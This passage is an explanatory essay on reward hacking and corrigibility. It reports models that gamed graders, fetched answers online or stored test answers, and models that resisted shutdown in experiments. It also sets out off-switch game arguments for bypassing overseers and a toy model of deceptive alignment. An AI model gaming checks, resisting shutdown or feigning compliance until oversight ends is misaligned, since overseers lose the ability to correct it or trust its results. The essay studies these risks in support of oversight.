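Here *χ*² (chi-squared) is another measure of the distance between two policies. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times as likely each outcome has become, while *χ*² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 at a *χ*² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At a *χ*² of 4, the same proxy gain could come with a true loss. The choice of measure matters most for rare events. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.013 has a *χ*² of about 1,000.

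Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on flawed proxies with various limits and with none. The table gives the true reward, where higher (closer to zero) is better:

| Simulation | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | *χ*² limit on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
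| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a limit, every policy did much worse than the one it was supposed to improve. When a language model was trained on a small reward model and scored by a larger one, its score also fell without a limit, from 16.37 to 9.16, but rose to 16.81 with a KL limit and 16.94 with a *χ*² limit.

The limits also restricted improvement. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the *χ*² limit allowed about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but in the pandemic simulation it allowed only 11%. These figures are for the best strength of each limit, which the researchers, like Gao and colleagues, could identify only because they could measure the true reward.

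### Training without the penalty

Developers have run a similar experiment on real language models in mathematics and programming, where an automatic grader replaces the reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe for such tasks, has no KL penalty, and *UloRL* (2025) follows it in omitting one. DAPO still limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to make any token much more or less likely than it was under the version of the model that produced the answer. But small updates accumulate, and nothing in the recipe pulls the model back towards its starting point.

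The main benefit is that training can continue for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that with a fixed reference model, training on automatically checked answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty comes to outweigh the reward. It is harder to say how much DAPO gained from dropping the penalty, since it also changed the sampling of problems, the clipping and the treatment of overlong answers.

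Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of its attempts and fools the checker in 1%. Both kinds of answer score 1, so in the best model under any penalty, however weak, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and honest solutions remain 20 times as common as hacks. Even with a very weak penalty, only about 5% of that model's answers would be hacks. With no penalty, a model that always hacks scores as well as one that never does, and the outcome depends on the details of training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then makes no reference to the original model, which could lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the reward does not test.

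The penalty protects less on hard problems. If the original model never solves a problem honestly, only hacks score, and a weak penalty will not stop the model from learning them.

Training on checked answers has gone wrong. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes medical models that earned reward by stating the right answer immediately, without the reasoning their trainers wanted. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Moya and colleagues on the conditions under which a fixed, imperfect checker raises the reward while correctness falls. It also cites a finding that consistently accepting the same kind of wrong answer can ruin training in ways the checker's overall error rate would not predict. These failures come from the checkers, so they are not evidence that a KL penalty would have prevented them. *Honesty Is a Race* also reports an argument that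 reinforcement learning keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even without the penalty, which may be why dropping it has not done more obvious damage.

Some developers kept the penalty but reset its reference point during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) retains the penalty to stabilise training, keep answers varied and reduce overfitting to false reward signals. When the penalty starts to dominate, the trainers replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. In theory, *k* rounds of training with resets between them should end at the same place as one round with a penalty of *β*/*k*, since each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(*r*/*β*). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but that resets led to a significantly higher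 true reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes, which the theory ignores. Resets still weaken the constraint, because the penalty then limits how fast the model moves away from the original but not how far it eventually goes.

A developer can most safely drop the penalty when the checker compares a final answer with a known correct one and has few errors for the model to find. Even then, the score covers only part of what people want. The medical models gave correct answers, and a model that improves at mathematics may get worse at conversation. Dropping the penalty is reasonable if the checker withstands a determined search for its mistakes and someone separately tests the abilities it does not measure. A learned reward model rarely withstands such a search.

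### Closing shortcuts in the training environment

Designers can also leave the objective unchanged and remove opportunities to exploit it. Unlike inoculation prompting, which permits shortcuts, this approach stops shortcuts from earning a reward. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a programming model to fix real bugs from public software projects. The correct fixes are usually online, so the team removed the known ways to reach them from the training environment. As the model improved, it found other ways to retrieve them.

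Cutting the model off from the internet would have stopped it from looking up the answers, but it needed access to install software and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for downloading from it, and told the model that the action was prohibited. In a training run without this blocker, the model learned to look up the answers. In a run with it, the model worked longer on each bug, and the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns. The team reports, based on its own reading of the model's attempts, that the blocker "effectively eliminated" reward hacking.

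This limit is narrower than a KL penalty. It doesn't block shortcuts that fall outside the rule, and a model whose objective is to satisfy its grader, as seemed to be the case with the late version of o3, would still have that objective. But it reduces performance only slightly, because an honest programmer seldom needs the blocked commands.

### Why one check is not enough

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team argues that no fixed check can stay reliable while the model it checks keeps improving. A good check would have to be cheap enough to use throughout training, reflect what the user really wants, and withstand a model that is trying to pass. The team finds that the usual checks each lack one of these qualities:

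| Check | Cheap enough for training | Reflects what the user wants | Hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

When the team trained models to build web pages, for instance, a judge that looked at the code and screenshots favoured longer code, and the models wrote more and more of it. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not have this weakness. In another experiment, a judge chose the best of up to four programs. Four rounds of improved instructions raised its accuracy to 67.4%, but a fifth, more detailed set reduced it to 59.6%.

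For bug fixing, the team combined tests with a monitor that reviewed everything the model did and penalised suspicious ways of finding information. A reviewing model regularly examined new attempts, and the team added recurring tricks to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
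| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitor probably made the model much better at fixing bugs, although someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it had made the model worse. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monitor itself decided which passes were clean, and training had rewarded the model for not triggering it. Any trick that the monitor missed counts as an honest solution.

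Tests that the model never sees avoid this circularity. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 30 large tasks with visible tests of individual features, then used hidden tests that combined those features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test would need both. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the runs with the widest gaps between visible and hidden scores, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that stored the answers to the visible tests.

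An agent that honestly tries to make its features work together and fails produces the same gap as one that cheats, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. In both cases the visible tests were misleading, and searching for longer did not reliably correct this.

### What the limits cost

Limits can reduce performance, and a more capable model will find more ways around a fixed rule. On this view, developers should focus on better objectives and let the model optimise freely.

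Some limits are much more burdensome than others. The pandemic simulation shows that staying close to an existing policy can rule out most of the possible improvement, and a fixed KL penalty can halt training. Checks at well-chosen moments are much less burdensome. In a preliminary study in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a programming agent's work multiplied the total cost by 2.32, and the agent solved 76.0% of its tasks. Checking only when the agent was about to finish, which was 4% of the steps, multiplied the cost by 1.29, and the agent solved 76.6%. These checks chose between possible actions and did not look for cheating, so the figures indicate what supervision might cost but don't measure how much hacking it would catch.

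Better models do not remove the need for limits. Even the strongest models that Zhao and colleagues tested had a gap between their results on visible and hidden tests, and the Qwen team had to keep updating its checks. The updates worked because people could examine what the model was doing and change the rules before the next round of training.

A KL penalty or a quantiliser does not need updating for each new shortcut, because it restricts all unfamiliar behaviour, including good ideas that nobody has had before. Developers who want a model to go well beyond what its predecessor could do therefore have to loosen these limits, and then depend more on closing particular shortcuts and on people who notice new ones.

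## The power to correct or stop an optimiser, and when it could be given up

Updating the checks on a system, as the Qwen team did, works only if the system lets people correct it. An optimiser with a fixed goal can have a reason to resist correction.

### Why a fixed goal can lead to resistance

Suppose the gardener plans to stop her robot once the tomatoes have 5 litres of water. The robot counts only the water that reaches the tomatoes, so it scores 5 if she stops it and 10 if it hides the off switch. Being able to predict that her intervention will lower its score is enough to give it a reason to hide the switch, even if it has no fear of being switched off. It has a similar reason to stop her from adding beans to its goal, because a robot whose goal included beans would give the tomatoes less water.

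AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under these conditions, a corrigible system shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from asking, does not try to get itself shut down, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job.

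The argument that a system would resist shutdown depends on what else the system cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a request to shut down is also evidence that something may be wrong. He compares this with his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A system that is far from perfectly obedient can still stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe.

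Thorstad is right that the desire to finish a task does not by itself lead to resistance. But the gardener's robot has a proxy objective that leaves out her wishes, so her request gives it no reason to stop. Only experiments can show how closely trained systems resemble that robot.

Thorstad describes one such experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found ways to keep solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a separate test on three models, researchers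 at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown by explaining to the models how to comply.

These results suggest that the models resisted shutdown mostly because they had a task to finish and no clear instruction to abandon it. The models are no longer the newest, and nothing serious depended on whether they shut down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most AI agents will treat their goals as settled. It acknowledges the rival view of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that training AIs to defer could make their deference stable.

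### The off-switch game

A system that is unsure of its goal may have a reason not to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what a person wants, but which does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth 2 to the person with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. The robot knows only these odds, but the person knows which case they are in. The expected values are:

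- Acting: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. This is because the person blocks the action only when it would harm her.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *q* in both cases. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 2 × (1 − *q*) − 0.3 × 3 × *q*, or 1.4 − 2.3*q*. This falls below the value of acting once *q* exceeds about 0.39. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 0.25.

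The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, and if the person might be wrong, it has a reason to bypass her. This is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

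People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more errors. With *β* = 1, she allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, and deferring to her is worth about 1.19. With *β* = 5, deferring is worth about 0.52, only slightly more than acting without deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

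Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates cannot choose useful actions to propose. This loss grows with the number of actions available. The robot may also have other ways to learn what the person wants. If it could disable the switch, find out whether the action is good and then decide, it would get the full 1.4 without depending on a person who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model.

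### When the machine is wrong about its own uncertainty

The calculation assumes that the robot's odds are correct. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 but the robot estimates 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot acts without asking and gets 0.5 on average, although deferring would have yielded about 1.29. Its overconfidence leads it to bypass the person who could have corrected that mistake.

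*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how damaging such a mistake can be. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person giving it orders knows which value the risky option has. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot always takes the risky option, whatever the person orders. As a result, the −50 outcome occurs in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the most anyone could gain.

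An off switch helps only if it overrides the robot's choice. A faulty robot that is free to ignore the switch will do so, because it expects to gain by continuing. With an overriding switch, the person can order the safe option and stop the robot if it starts on the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch does not work, the average result is again a loss.

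Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even robots that work properly shut down. If the reward equals what the robot expected to earn by continuing, the robot should be indifferent, but then a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it. The override is better because it works even if the robot's reward function is wrong, as long as the robot cannot bypass the override.

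A robot can also fail to consider something the person cares about. For example, a car that has no concept of travel sickness may treat an order to slow down as a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) finds that such a robot obeys less than it should, whereas irrelevant extra features make a robot more obedient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

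### When each side knows something different

A correct model of the person's goals is still not enough to make deferring the best choice. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

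| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected value is 1. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by running the older code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asking only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. So an AI that fully shares a rational user's goals can still have a reason to bypass her.

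In this example, the AI could tell the user which code it has. She could then make the right decision in every case, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. But giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange only limited messages, sometimes makes the AI defer less often.

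These models have one AI and one person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents which are each corrigible on their own can become incorrigible as a group when they respond to each other strategically. Testing each component of a larger system separately is therefore not enough to show that the whole system is corrigible.

### Building deference into the design

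Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, where the agent may be able to tamper with the reward. He instead proposes five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can justify a failure to defer.

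In a single step, the design works exactly as intended if the scores are correct. If they are slightly wrong, the chance of a failure is at most *Cε*, where *ε* combines errors in the scores and in planning, and *C* is smaller when the weights are further apart. However, the agent asks for approval before every action, so the person has to judge all of them.

The proof for many steps is much more limited. It requires a discount factor below 1/9, so the agent must give a reward one step away less than a ninth of the weight of an immediate one. At a discount factor of 0.1, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows about tenfold with each extra step, so it is soon too high to be useful. The guarantee that people benefit overall requires every safe step to achieve the highest possible task score, and even then it allows no error. Ranking the scores may still be a good idea, but the proof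 does not cover agents that plan far ahead.

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Some agents could delay their own shutdown. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for making short and long runs equally likely.

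The agents learned this almost perfectly, but Thorstad objects that the method can reduce performance, a loss he calls a safety tax. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an indifferent agent still chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. When a job clearly benefits from a longer run, a person could set the running time instead, which would preserve most of the benefit without giving the agent a reason to extend its own run.

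### The argument for keeping the constraint

Even a system that has always accepted correction may behave differently once people lose the power to correct it. The argument for keeping that power has four premises:

1. Past results fixed the system's inner objective only as far as they could distinguish it from other objectives.
2. The system produced those results while the constraint was in place.
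3. Removing the constraint is itself a distribution shift, because the system then has options, or faces consequences, that it did not have before.
4. Nobody has a general method for ruling out that this shift will lead to harmful behaviour.

It follows that a good record under the constraint is not enough to justify removing it.

The CoinRun agent illustrates the first premise, since its perfect training record did not show whether it had learned to pursue the coin. A buyer who has made 400 good purchases under a £5,000 limit illustrates the second and third. His record includes no purchase of £50,000, and no supplier has had reason to offer him a bribe on that scale. Lifting the limit changes what he can do and how other people treat him. The change would be small if he never had reason to spend more than £800, so the premise matters most for constraints that often affect what the system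 does.

The argument for keeping the constraint requires only that a harmful difference between the learned and intended objectives is possible and that nobody can exclude it. Krakovna and Kramar's proof that an agent will probably avoid shutdown in some new situations assumes more. Like the counting arguments that Belrose and Pope reject, it treats every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely. Thorstad objects that trained systems usually cope well with unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. His criticism of the proof is sound, but it does not refute the argument for the constraint, which does not assume that all objectives are equally likely.

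The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Abram Demski (2021) wrote in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that most work on inner alignment had been informal or semi-formal. A comment on that post explains that a low average error is not enough when rare errors could be catastrophic. People who remove a constraint need an argument that the system will be safe without it, and the absence of known faults is not such an argument.

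Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that does something harmful if that program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A program that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. People may still be able to verify particular agents, and Nayebi shows that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, though such a check doesn't rule out harm in later steps.

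### Deceptive alignment

The argument is strongest if the system has information about the constraint and behaves well because of it, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. They expect varied training to eventually force a network to represent the outer objective accurately. Training may make that objective the network's own, or the network may represent it only as a fact about how others judge its behaviour and keep pursuing a different objective.

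In one example, a robot runs five times on a small grid. Its programmers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. The programmers correct it only during the first two runs, which are its training. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. It therefore reaches B most often by doing what the programmers want until training ends.

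If the programmers had been ready to correct the robot after every run, it could have reached B only once. A constraint that stays in place therefore limits the damage even when nobody has discovered the robot's real goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, it must understand that it is being selected for some objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A plan to remove the constraint after a period of good behaviour would help satisfy the third condition if the system knew about it.

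Good behaviour in tests cannot distinguish a deceptive system from an honest one if both would behave well. Suppose one system in 100 is deceptive. After a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that it is deceptive is still one in 100. If the bad systems were instead unreliable and failed one test in 100 on average, passing 1,000 tests without a failure would reduce the chance that a system is bad to less than one in two million.

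This account of deceptive alignment is theoretical. A deceptive system must care about what happens after training. A tendency to please graders is not enough, because it can make a model behave well whenever no grader is visible, even if the model has no long-term plan. Still, someone considering whether to remove a constraint should not treat good behaviour under it as evidence against deceptive alignment.

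### The case for removing it

People have to decide whether to keep the constraint before they know whether the system is well aligned and could do without it. The system's willingness to accept the constraint doesn't show that it is aligned, since a deceptive system would accept it too. Even with an aligned system, the constraint can still be useful, because the system can lack information that a person has. In the off-switch game, the robot shares the person's goals completely and still gains 0.9 by letting her decide.

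Constraints are proxies too, and they can block good actions. A spending limit stands in for "do not waste money" and sometimes prevents a bargain. Developers had good reasons to drop the KL penalty in some kinds of training, and Thorstad's safety tax is real. But blocking a good action usually does less harm than allowing a bad one. Refusing a purchase loses only the value of that purchase, whereas a buyer with no limit could spend everything. This reasoning fails where doing nothing is dangerous. If a car must leave a level crossing before a train arrives, a brake that anyone can press could kill the passengers. Designers should then change the constraint, for example by letting the car clear the crossing before it stops.

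Overseers may also be worse judges than the system. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain. As the robot learns what she wants, it obeys less often, until it follows only correct orders.

That result assumes that the robot's model is correct, and Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience while models remain imperfect. A person who judges ordinary decisions poorly may still recognise a disaster. She may choose worse routes than her car but notice that it is heading for a river. Designers can therefore let a system make routine choices while people keep the power to stop it. They should also give overseers the information they need to judge well. In the file-deletion example, the AI only had to tell the user which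 code it had.

The most persuasive reply is that people could extend trust in steps, as employers do when they raise a new buyer's spending limit from £1,000 to £5,000 after a good year. Each step gives evidence of how the optimiser behaves with a little more freedom, which answers much of the second premise. This approach works if failures at each step are tolerable, people notice them before the next step, and they can restore the old limit.

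Sudden improvements in ability undermine this approach. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI whose goal is to press its own shutdown button, which it can reach only by breaking out of an inner enclosure. If it becomes able to break out, it shuts itself down, which warns people before it can escape the outer enclosure. A proof that this is safe would have to assume that the AI does not become able to escape both enclosures at once, and that people heed the warning.

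A deceptive system could also behave well at every step that people can reverse, and wait to misbehave until they take one that they can't. Extending trust gradually is a good way to relax a constraint, but success at reversible steps therefore gives much weaker support for taking an irreversible one.

### Evidence for relaxing a constraint

The most useful evidence comes from situations where the constraint is absent but the possible damage is small. A company could let a buyer make some purchases without approval and review them afterwards. If skipping approval saves £10 per purchase and a bad purchase costs £10,000, skipping it saves money overall only if it leads to fewer than one bad purchase in 1,000. About 3,000 independent purchases without a bad one would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Purchases that someone approved in advance do not count towards the 3,000,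 and neither do purchases of pencils if the company plans to let the buyer order machinery.

Records of past interventions help to show the losses a constraint causes. Suppose overseers blocked 200 actions, and a later audit finds that 190 were good and 10 were bad. If blocking a good action loses 2 units of value and blocking a bad one saves 3, the overseers lost 380 units and saved 30, so the company should stop reviewing that kind of action. If one of the 10 bad actions would have lost 1,000 units, the company should keep reviewing them and try to do so more accurately.

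If a system might recognise a test, researchers need evidence about how it works inside as well as how it behaves. They would have to identify what the system is pursuing, predict from this how it will act without the constraint, and confirm the prediction by changing the system's internal values. They have done this for the plans of a small Sokoban-playing system, but not for its objective. Until they can do it for much larger systems, the case for giving up the final power to stop such a system will remain weak, however good its record is.

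People need less evidence for a change that they can undo:

| Relaxation | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Raise a buyer's spending limit | Yes, though they may not recover money already spent |
| Review one action in ten instead of all of them | Yes, if they keep records of the rest |
| Train a model without a KL penalty | Yes, if they keep the earlier model and have not yet put the new one to use |
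| Let a system run a service that staff used to run | Only while enough staff can still do the work |
| Let a system alter its off switch or build successors without one | Possibly not |
| Publish a model's weights | No, because other people will have copies |

Whether giving up a constraint is reversible also depends on who can restore it. A spending limit has little effect if the buyer can reset it, just as Brand's patients could switch off their warning device, or if managers never enforce it. The power to restore a constraint should therefore belong to someone other than the system it restrains, and that person should test that power regularly.

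Relaxing a constraint on one copy of a system is also safer than relaxing it on all copies at once. Hubinger and colleagues cite a scenario of Christiano's in which many deceptive systems stop cooperating at the same time, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when people depend on them most. People could probably recover if one system failed, but they might not if all of them failed together. A company that wants to remove a constraint can start with a few copies and make sure that the others, still constrained, can take over the work.
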